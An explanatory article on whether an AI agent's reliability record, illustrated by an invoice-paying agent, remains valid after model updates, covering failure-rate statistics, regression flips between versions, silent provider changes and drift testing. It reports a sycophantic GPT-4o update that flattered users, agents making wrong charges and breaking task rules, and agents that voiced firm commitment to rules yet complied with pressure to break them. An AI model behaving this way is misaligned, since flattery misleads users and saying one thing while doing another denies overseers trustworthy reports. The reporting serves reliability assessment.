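# Does an AI Agent's Reliability Record Survive a Model Update?

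## What is a reliability record, and what is it a record of?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking something up, sending a message or moving money, and other software carries them out. Organisations often start by having people approve each consequential action, then check less once the agent has worked well for a while. The agent's reliability record is the count of successes and failures behind the decision to check less. Models change often, and when an operator replaces the model inside a working agent, somebody has to decide whether to continue the count or restart it from zero.

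Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it against the purchase order, and either pays it or passes it to a member of staff. It has paid 4,600 invoices without a wrong payment, and the company no longer approves its payments in advance. The company is about to replace the model that the agent runs on.

The model is the trained neural network that turns text into text, and a model version is one release of it. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that feeds in the invoice and turns the model's output into a payment order. The configuration is everything that shapes the agent's behaviour: model version, settings, instructions, tools, memory, scaffold and permissions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a similar list of what can change in an agent,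 and adds learned skills, subagents and the routing of work between components. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, treat what a user authorises as the model plus its harness, because someone who watched only the model would miss changes in the parts that select and execute its actions. On either account, the 4,600 payments are the record of a configuration, and the model is one part of it.

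They are also the record of one kind of work. A system's operational profile is the mix of tasks it meets in use, with their frequencies. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on one task drawn at random from that mix. Engineers first used the pfd for equipment that acts only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. It also suits an invoice agent, as long as the company has defined what counts as a failure. A mistaken payment that a reviewer stopped should count as a failure, even though no money was lost. A duplicate payment that nobody has noticed yet is recorded as a success.

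Earned autonomy is permission to act with less supervision, granted because of such a record. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a post summarising Amazon Web Services' advice to a US standards agency, describes the usual route. At first, a person makes the final decision on high-consequence actions such as financial transactions. The organisation logs the agent's recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome. If the log shows sustained agreement, people review that type of operation afterwards instead of approving it beforehand, and the agent may later get full autonomy for it. The post also warns that model updates can change behaviour and asks for automated testing after them.

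The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets numerical thresholds for promoting an agent through four levels, from "Intern" to "Principal". An agent must spend at least two weeks at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third. Promotion to the third level requires accuracy above 95%, and promotion to the fourth requires accuracy above 99%. The framework sets no minimum number of tasks, although that number matters a great deal.

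### What 4,600 clean invoices show

If the pfd is p, the agent handles one invoice correctly with probability 1 − p, and n invoices in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A short run without mistakes is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails on 1 invoice in 100 still has a 37% chance of handling 100 in a row correctly.

To get a bound on p, ask how bad the agent could be before a clean run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the limiting value of p solves

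(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n tasks without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the pfd is below about 3/n. Medical researchers have used the rule for decades, and drug companies use it to estimate an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, reports that it appeared in the medical literature as early as 1975.

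Under the rule, an agent on the Alliance's ladder that gets all 30 of its tasks right in eight weeks has an accuracy of 100%, but its probability of failure on demand (pfd) could still be nearly 1 in 10.

A stricter standard replaces 0.05 with 0.01. Since ln 0.01 is about −4.6, the bound becomes 4.6/n, and 4,600 clean invoices support a pfd below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same record supports about 1 in 1,500. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) also gives a figure of about 4,600 failure-free demands, and 46,000 for a pfd of 1 in 10,000, because a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many demands. A single wrong payment among the 4,600 would weaken the 99% bound to about 1 in 700.

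"99% confidence" means that if the pfd were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a run this clean would occur at most about one time in a hundred. At a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000, the company should still expect four or five wrong payments in the next 4,600. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the point in Bayesian terms in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it on the evidence. An observer who starts from almost complete ignorance and then watches a program run for some period without failing should give it only even odds of lasting as long again. The same result holds for invoices instead of hours. If every pfd was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m invoices are all clean after n clean invoices is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half for another 4,600.

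### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, so there is a single p to estimate. They also assume that the tasks already counted are a fair sample of the tasks to come, and that failures are independent from one task to the next. How often real software meets these conditions is disputed. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think it seldom does. One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows, so that it works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail the next time. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before the next leap day.

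In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply that leaving relevant dates out of a test is a textbook sampling mistake and no reason to abandon statistics. They defend the assumptions for reactor protection systems, where demands are so rare that the outcome of one can hardly depend on that of another a year earlier.

An invoice agent is a harder case than a reactor because its tasks arrive in batches, many of them nearly identical, and it may carry memory from one to the next. Suppose, as an extreme, that the 4,600 invoices came from 46 suppliers with 100 each, and that the agent either always or never reads a given supplier's layout correctly. The company then has only 46 independent tests. They are excellent evidence about those 46 suppliers, but by the rule of three, the failure rate for a new supplier could still be as high as about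 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how assessors can make cautious reliability claims when they doubt that their tests are independent.

A conventional program that fails on some input will in principle fail on it every time, so the uncertainty is about when that input will next arrive. An agent built on a language model may also handle the same invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore lists consistency, meaning the same behaviour on repeated runs under identical conditions, as a separate dimension of reliability. The pfd can account for this variation because it averages over runs as well as invoices. But one correct payment is weaker evidence that the agent will handle that invoice correctly again than it would be for conventional software.

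The assumption about the mix of tasks can fail even if the agent doesn't change. For example, a record built between March and August contains no year-end closing. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a modest change in operational profile from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software's behaviour. A record of ordinary work also doesn't cover attacks. Zhang and Zhang point out that evidence of competence does not establish that an agent resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Unless the 4,600 invoices included such attempts, the record provides almost no evidence of how the agent would handle them.

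A change of model version breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. The other two assumptions mostly hold, because suppliers send the same invoices regardless of the model and those invoices vary as much as before, though the mix can still shift indirectly if the new model passes different cases to staff. There are now two unknown error rates, p_old and p_new. The probability of the 4,600 clean payments is (1 − p_old)^4600, which does not depend on p_new. The new version's own record has n = 0, and (1 − p_new)^0 equals 1 for every possible p_new, so that record is consistent with any error rate from 0 to 1. The old payments are evidence about the new version only if we add some belief about how p_old and p_new are related.

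That belief can be badly wrong even when a change was meant as a repair. Littlewood observes that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that the history before the fix does not show what effect the fix had.

### Why people want to reuse old evidence

Starting again from zero is practical when the target is modest. The software-based protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to achieve a pfd no worse than 1 in 1,000, the same level that the invoice record supports, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence, according to Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 letter. Stricter targets quickly become impractical. If the first 4,600 invoices took half a year, supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take five years of failure-free work on an unchanged configuration, and supporting a claim of 1 in a million would take five centuries.

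Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper is known for arguing that testing provides too little evidence to confirm very high reliability, and that better statistics can't solve this. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. An observer with no prior belief would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure, more than 100,000 years, just to have even odds that it would run for another billion. A strong prior belief can't easily make up for the missing evidence. In one of their examples, the requirement is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts a thousand hours. An observer who is satisfied after the test must have already given the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, so the test contributed very little. Littlewood and Strigini maintain their conclusion in a 2022 letter.

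So people look for evidence elsewhere, most obviously in the predecessor's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, describe assessors who face infeasible amounts of testing and turn to their experience with older, similar systems. They have a good statistical reason to do so. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when no failures have been observed, partly because different ways of expressing ignorance can then lead to conflicting advice.

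It is hard to say how much the older experience is worth, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini doubted each of the usual arguments. Experience with similar products counts only as far as the products are similar, and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software. Calculating a system's reliability from the known reliability of its parts typically assumes that the parts interact as the designer planned. A long series of small improvements can build trust in a mechanical product, but evidence from some large software systems suggested that fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

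In the invoice agent example, there are four broad answers to what happens to the 4,600 when the model changes.

- It can void the record and count from zero. Littlewood calls this the conservative course after a fix: treat the program as if it were new. Daniels and Tudor likewise hold that a reliability claim is valid only for the version tested. They would restart the count after any change, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data.
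- It can keep the record whole, so that the new model's first payment is number 4,601. This amounts to assuming that p_new is no larger than p_old. An operator who leaves the agent's permissions untouched through an update has in effect chosen this answer, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.
- It can discount the record, letting the old payments count for something but less than fresh ones. The discount then depends on how confident the company is that the new version is no worse, and Littlewood and colleagues have worked out formal ways of doing this.
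- It can keep the parts of the record that concern unchanged components. If ordinary code in the scaffold blocks duplicate invoice numbers, and nobody has touched that code, its history may still stand while the evidence about reading invoices lapses. Shajari proposes something of this kind for permissions, with a map of which evidence depends on which component, so that a change triggers re-evaluation only where it could matter.

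## How much does behaviour change from one model version to the next?

Developers usually announce a new model version with its average scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. An average can rise even though the new version fails on cases that the old one handled correctly. Suppose a company tries both versions on 1,000 test cases, and accuracy rises from 90% to 93%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
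|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 70 of the old version's mistakes and makes 40 new ones. Each of those 40 is a negative flip, a test case that goes from right to wrong after an update. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases, here 4%. The positive flip rate, which covers cases that go from wrong to right, is 7%. The gain in accuracy is the difference between the two rates, or 3 percentage points. The new version makes 70 errors in total, and more than half of them are on cases that the old version got right.

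Given only the two accuracy figures, the negative flip rate could be anywhere from zero, if every remaining error is an old one, to 7%, if every remaining error is new. If the two versions' errors were independent, it would be 0.90 × 0.07, or 6.3%.

Some researchers divide instead by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%. This second rate is more useful for judging a reliability record. An invoice agent with 4,600 correct payments and no wrong ones has cases only in the top row of the table. If the company replayed those invoices through the new model, the result could only match the old record or fall short of it. Any improvement would have to appear elsewhere, for example on invoices the old agent passed to staff.

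### Early work on flips

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies how updates affect people who have learned when to trust a system. In one example, a doctor uses software that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

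In one experiment, online workers played a game with an AI assistant that judged whether objects were defective. A worker who accepted the assistant's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Working out the answer independently earned nothing. Since the assistant was right 80% of the time, always accepting its answer also earned nothing on average, and workers could profit only by learning where it failed. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some assistants received an update that raised their accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced errors in new places, the team of worker and assistant did worse than teams that kept the 80% version.

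Flips can arise without any change in design or training data. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of images, but the two differed on 10.4%. If gains and losses balance, replacing one with the other produces about 5% negative flips with no gain in overall accuracy. Their remedy, focal distillation, trains the new network to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the cases the old one got right. In one experiment, it cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose slightly from 30.29% to 30.47%.

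In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to the subject by comparing the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models. In their best-known result, which *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) cites as evidence of drift, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that an early version of the test contained only primes, so a model that merely switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would appear to have lost an ability it may never have had. They argued that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of capability. This is a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse, but a change in behaviour still matters to anyone relying on a reliability record. If an agent used to hold doubtful invoices and now pays them, the company has a problem even if the new model is just as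 capable.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured flips in language models they had fine-tuned (trained further) for particular tasks. On a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9%, with negative flips on 10.3% of cases. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to follow the old model where the updated one was making mistakes and the new model elsewhere. This cut negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The adapter helped much less when the new version was far more accurate than the old one. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting a model from a provider usually lacks.

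### Successive versions of open models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five updates within four families of openly available models, on six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but negative flips occurred in all 30. The table shows two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school-level maths problems). "Lost" is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong.

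| Update | MMLU-Pro: accuracy change (points) | MMLU-Pro: lost | GSM8K: accuracy change (points) | GSM8K: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, the new versions got wrong between 24.7% and 29.3% of the questions the old versions had answered correctly, even where the average score rose a lot. The old versions were right on fewer than half of the questions, so some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The first GSM8K result is closer to an invoice agent's situation, because Qwen 2.5 already solved about nine problems in ten. Its successor failed 2.6% of the problems Qwen 2.5 had solved. The same rate on 4,600 replayed invoices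 would mean about 120 wrong payments. This is only an illustration, because these models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and a maths problem is a poor stand-in for an invoice, but 2.6% is 26 times the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that the clean record supports.

Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that might help an operator predict which cases will flip, including the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the two versions' output probabilities. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, and comparisons between versions often added information on code and harder maths, but no sign worked best everywhere. They also sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In three trials, the better warning sign caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. Only one trial produced a clear gain in accuracy, because returning cases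 to the old model also restores some of its mistakes.

Sheng and Lu ran each question once per version, with settings that always pick the most likely next word. A model in normal use may answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed answer between versions can be noise. To account for this, Cacioli asked each version the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% in Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% in Qwen 3, but 306 questions improved and 254 got worse by more than measurement noise could explain. The typical change among these was about nine more or nine fewer correct answers out of ten. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many such changes chance would produce. The 306 gains were just above the range expected from chance, and the 254 losses were within it.

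The models also got worse in different subjects. Qwen 3 got worse at law but improved in physics, economics and psychology, while Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and improved in the other three. For the Llama update, Cacioli compared single runs with repeated runs. A quarter of the flips in single runs could be explained by random variation between runs, and single runs missed 42% of the questions that had really changed. Flip counts from single runs are therefore rough estimates that can be too high or too low.

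Average scores can change a lot too, especially on qualities that developers advertise less than general ability. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five of what it calls trust benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and refusals. The tests used 200 questions from each benchmark and three prompt wordings. Scores moved by an average of 8.00 percentage points, ignoring direction, between one generation and the next. Sampling noise alone would have produced about 2.2 points under the paper's statistical reference model. The newer model scored lower in 47.5% of the comparisons. In one of the largest falls, Qwen's truthfulness score dropped from 51.3% to 24.7% in a single generation.

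Fan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their findings. They tested models with at most 12 billion parameters, all in compressed form. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard variants, and two of those used labels derived by rule. They didn't test closed commercial models or measure how much the results depended on which 200 questions they drew. Some model lines also grew in size between generations, though the average shift was still 7.68 points when size stayed constant. They conclude that a trust score applies to only one release, and that developers and buyers should measure it again after each materially new one.

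### What happens to agents

An agent takes many steps and can go wrong at any of them, so results from single questions may not carry over to agents. There is less evidence about successive versions of agents, but it shows a similar pattern. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained a web-browsing agent in stages and compared saved versions on 150 ordinary tasks, running each task three times. Each update in the first stage improved results on 23 to 28 tasks and worsened them on 19 to 21. The final update turned 48 failed runs into successes and 33 successful runs into failures, out of 450. The negative flip rate was therefore about 7%, even though the overall success rate rose by about 3 percentage points. These updates were further rounds of training on the same model, presumably a smaller change than a new commercial release.

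*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares 15 frontier models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Researchers at Princeton gave the models 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. They ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also tested the models with reworded instructions and with faults introduced into the tools.

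Their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Consistency stayed low across all the models and improved little over the two years, even though accuracy rose substantially. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency with robustness and the accuracy of the agent's own confidence, improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones.

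Recent models did estimate their own chances of success more accurately, and the newest ones broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. The most common violation for all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone whose agent pays invoices.

Whether reliability has risen as fast as capability depends on what "reliability" means. The Princeton team deliberately separated it from accuracy, so their score can stay the same while the number of failures falls. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) counts failures of every kind, so it improves when accuracy does. But if consistency hasn't improved, one correct payment still doesn't guarantee that the agent would handle the same invoice correctly again. The study used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, so other agents might show a different trend.

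Consistency also differs between makers. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compares coding agents and finds that the number of steps an agent took on the same task varied between runs by about 18% for Claude, 30% for GPT-5 and 58% for Llama 4. A company that changes supplier may get a much less predictable agent, even if its average success is the same.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent's instructions and memory keep its behaviour stable when the model changes, as some operators expect. They loaded the same persona, memory and rules onto three open models from different makers. The persona was an office assistant that treated rules as non-negotiable, and the memory described three occasions when the assistant had refused to cut corners. The researchers asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between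 policy and pressure, gave it a multiple-choice dilemma from one of 12 regulated fields, and then challenged its decision.

In all 5,760 runs, the agent's opening answer expressed a strong or absolute commitment to the rules. After the challenge, agents with the persona and memory complied in 97.1% of runs on Gemma, 94.5% on DeepSeek and 93.8% on GLM. Reloading the same model changed its compliance rate by less than one percentage point, so Gemma's lead was larger than ordinary variation. DeepSeek and GLM were indistinguishable. The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other two. Adding a note saying that the model had changed and telling the agent to stick to its documented identity didn't help any of them.

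These swaps were between models from different makers, so they are better evidence about changing supplier than about upgrading. The test was also small, with 96 different items. But it gives a good reason not to rely on asking a new model whether it will follow the payment policy, since the answer was the same whether or not the agent went on to break the rules.

Changing the model can also affect how well an agent uses its saved notes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, take notes on 48 invented histories and then answer questions using either their own notes or each other's. Reading the other model's notes instead of its own raised one model's accuracy by 9.91 points and lowered the other's by 13.28. When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead, swapping the writer made almost no difference.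 Most errors with free-form notes came from facts the writer had left out, and rewriting the notes afterwards never restored 90% of the reader's normal performance. An invoice agent that has kept its own notes on suppliers' habits may therefore misread or miss something after a model update, so the company should keep the original invoices and correspondence to let the new model rebuild the notes.

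### Is the old record a safe lower bound?

Someone who knows nothing else about two successive versions should usually expect the newer one to be better. Accuracy rose in nearly all of Sheng and Lu's comparisons, and the newest agents in the Princeton study broke fewer rules. A company might therefore treat the old agent's record as a minimum for the new one, and assume that if the old agent failed on fewer than 1 invoice in 1,000, the new one will too.

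But a minimum has to hold for the company's own kind of work, and a better general average doesn't guarantee that. Qwen 3, for example, was better overall but worse at law. In Fan and colleagues' audit, the newer model did worse almost half the time, on qualities that plausibly matter for an agent with access to money.

Benchmarks are also too coarse to measure reliability at this level. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score of 93% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. If the new model mishandles a type of credit note that appears in 1 invoice in 500, its accuracy falls by 0.2 points. That drop is too small to notice in a benchmark score, but it is twice the failure rate the company thought it had ruled out. Over the next 4,600 invoices, the company should expect about nine wrong payments from this cause alone.

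Cacioli found that the new version did worse on most of the questions the old version nearly always got right, and better on most of those it nearly always got wrong. This is partly regression toward the mean. An extreme score usually contains some luck, and it has more room to move in one direction than the other. Cacioli excluded questions that both versions always got right, so the pattern exaggerates the danger for truly easy work. Still, a company grants an agent autonomy because its record is exceptionally clean, and such a record is more likely than an average one to have been lucky.

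Even a new version that fails less often can cost the company more money. The company has probably concentrated its remaining checks where it knows the old agent was weak, perhaps on new suppliers or foreign currencies. If the new agent handles those well but sometimes misreads invoices from a supplier the company has used for ten years, its errors will reach the bank without review. The company would then be in the same position as the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example, who kept trusting the software for elderly patients after it was no longer reliable for them.

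None of this makes a large rise in failures likely. As Echterhoff and colleagues point out, the negative flip rate can't exceed the new version's own error rate, so negative flips must become rare as that error rate approaches zero. On routine invoices, a strong new model might produce none. But the studies above measured systems that fail far more often than once in 1,000 tasks, and the lowest loss rate in Sheng and Lu's results is 2.6%. The studies suggest that the new version is probably no worse on average, but they don't show how confident a company can be about tasks that the old version almost never failed.

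## How do unannounced changes happen, and how can they be detected?

An agent's behaviour can change even if the company using it hasn't replaced its model. A silent update is a change in a served model's behaviour that the provider doesn't tell users about. If one happened while the invoice agent was building its record, two different systems handled the 4,600 payments, and only some of those payments are evidence about the system now in use.

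### What a fixed name promises

Most companies rent their models. Their software sends requests to the provider through an application programming interface (API), and each request names the model that should answer it. The name may be a pinned version, which the provider promises not to change, or an alias, which the provider may point at a newer version.

An alias and a pinned version can have similar names. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated release of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Aliases with "latest" in the name are easier to recognise. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four changes to the model behind chat-latest between 24 June and 24 November 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google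 points aliases such as gemini-flash-latest to a different model with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email.

Pinned versions don't last forever either. The providers' policies differ in how much warning they give and in what happens to requests that still use the old name:

| Provider | Minimum notice before retirement | Later requests to the old name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
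| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | 2 weeks for previews | May go to a newer model |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the six months its policy sets for generally available models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired 61 days after notice. If the invoice company handles 4,600 invoices in half a year, it would handle about 1,500 in 61 days. Even if the replacement model processed all of those correctly in a parallel trial, the rule of three would only support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 500.

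The last column of the table matters more for a reliability record. A failed request stops the invoice agent and somebody investigates, but if the provider sends the request to another model, the agent keeps paying invoices. Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing gemini-3.7-flash for general use. Its public log contains no earlier warning of the switch, though Google may have emailed customers. In September, according to the same log, Google said its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows Google deprecating Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and routing its requests to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December.

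Google announced these changes, but a company that didn't read the announcements would have had a different model under the old name. Google's practice varies between its services. On its cloud platform, a request to a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google's *model versions*.

### What can change while the name stays the same

A promise to pin a version is mainly a promise about the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic says that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. It does update the systems around the model, and it warns that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Several things can change:

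- The serving software groups requests together, runs the model and picks each word from the model's probabilities. A bug or an optimisation here can change the answers.
- Providers may run one model on several kinds of chip, each with its own low-level code.
- A provider can do the arithmetic at lower numerical precision, which is faster and cheaper but slightly changes the probabilities.
- The router decides which group of servers handles a request, and those servers may have different settings.
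- Default instructions and settings can change, especially if the provider also runs the scaffold. In October 2026, OpenAI changed how its hosted agents shorten long conversations by default. In November, Google changed the default model for its hosted Antigravity agent.
- Safety filters can block or interrupt work that they previously allowed. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment during agent work, and these checks can stop a conversation for review.

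Customers usually can't see which of these has changed. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a developer on Google's forum reports that the model's answers when scoring batches of 33 short audio clips had recently become less consistent, although the settings had stayed the same since April. The developer asks whether Google replaced the model, but the cause could equally have been a serving change or a difference in the clips. *Model comparison pages*, a post on OpenAI's forum, rejects the company's promise that versioned models behave consistently and accuses it of "stealth changes", but offers no measurements.

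### Cases that the companies have described

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

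The update had passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. In ChatGPT, the name GPT-4o worked as an alias, so the model behind it could change. A business using a dated version through the API had some protection.

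*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's serving systems that made some answers worse during August and early September 2025. Anthropic hadn't changed the models' weights, so pinning a model version didn't protect against these bugs.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug, a configuration error on some of Google's TPU chips, occasionally made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, parts of the system calculated word probabilities at different numerical precisions, so they got different results for which word was most likely. In 2024, engineers had installed a workaround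 for a related fault. When they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely word from consideration.

Anthropic's own evaluations didn't clearly reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic needed weeks to find the bugs even with full access to its own servers, so a customer running a few test prompts a day could easily miss them.

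A more recent case is closer to the invoice example. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them. The bug had made the models worse at understanding images, and OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that read scanned invoices during those three days would have built its record on the faulty system. The fix would then have changed the agent's behaviour, although the model name stayed the same.

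### The CrowdStrike outage

Conventional software has the same problem when a supplier carefully controls only some kinds of change. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Customers could choose to stay one or two releases behind the newest version of the program. But CrowdStrike also sent out frequent content files, which defined the suspicious behaviour the program looked for, and these went to all customers regardless of that choice.

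On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers needed manual repair. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis found that the new file used 21 input values while the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value from memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had not triggered the fault because they accepted any value in the 21st position.

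CrowdStrike had released the file without fully testing it on a live system. In its preliminary review, it said it had relied partly on its automated content checker, which had a bug, and partly on the success of earlier files of the same type. It had used a good record to justify less testing of a new file that the record didn't cover. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for content files and gave customers more control over when they received them.

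An AI provider's default instructions, filters and routing rules are like these content files. They can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can, but they have no version number that the customer can pin.

### Comparing answers before and after

A simple way to look for silent updates is to send the same prompt every day and check that the answer is identical, but this produces many false alarms. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to the same open Qwen model, with the setting that always picks the most likely word, and got 80 different answers. The number of requests that a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. If two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of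 the answer then differs too.

A statistical test instead compares the range of answers before and after:

1. While the agent is working well, the company chooses a fixed set of probe prompts and collects several answers to each.
2. Later, it sends the same prompts with the same settings and collects new answers.
3. It calculates how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. It shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates the difference each time, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test raises an alarm.

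In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin measure the difference with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its squared form, it is

MMD² = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new),

where S is the average similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt. A simple measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If nothing has changed, an old answer is as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the result is close to zero.

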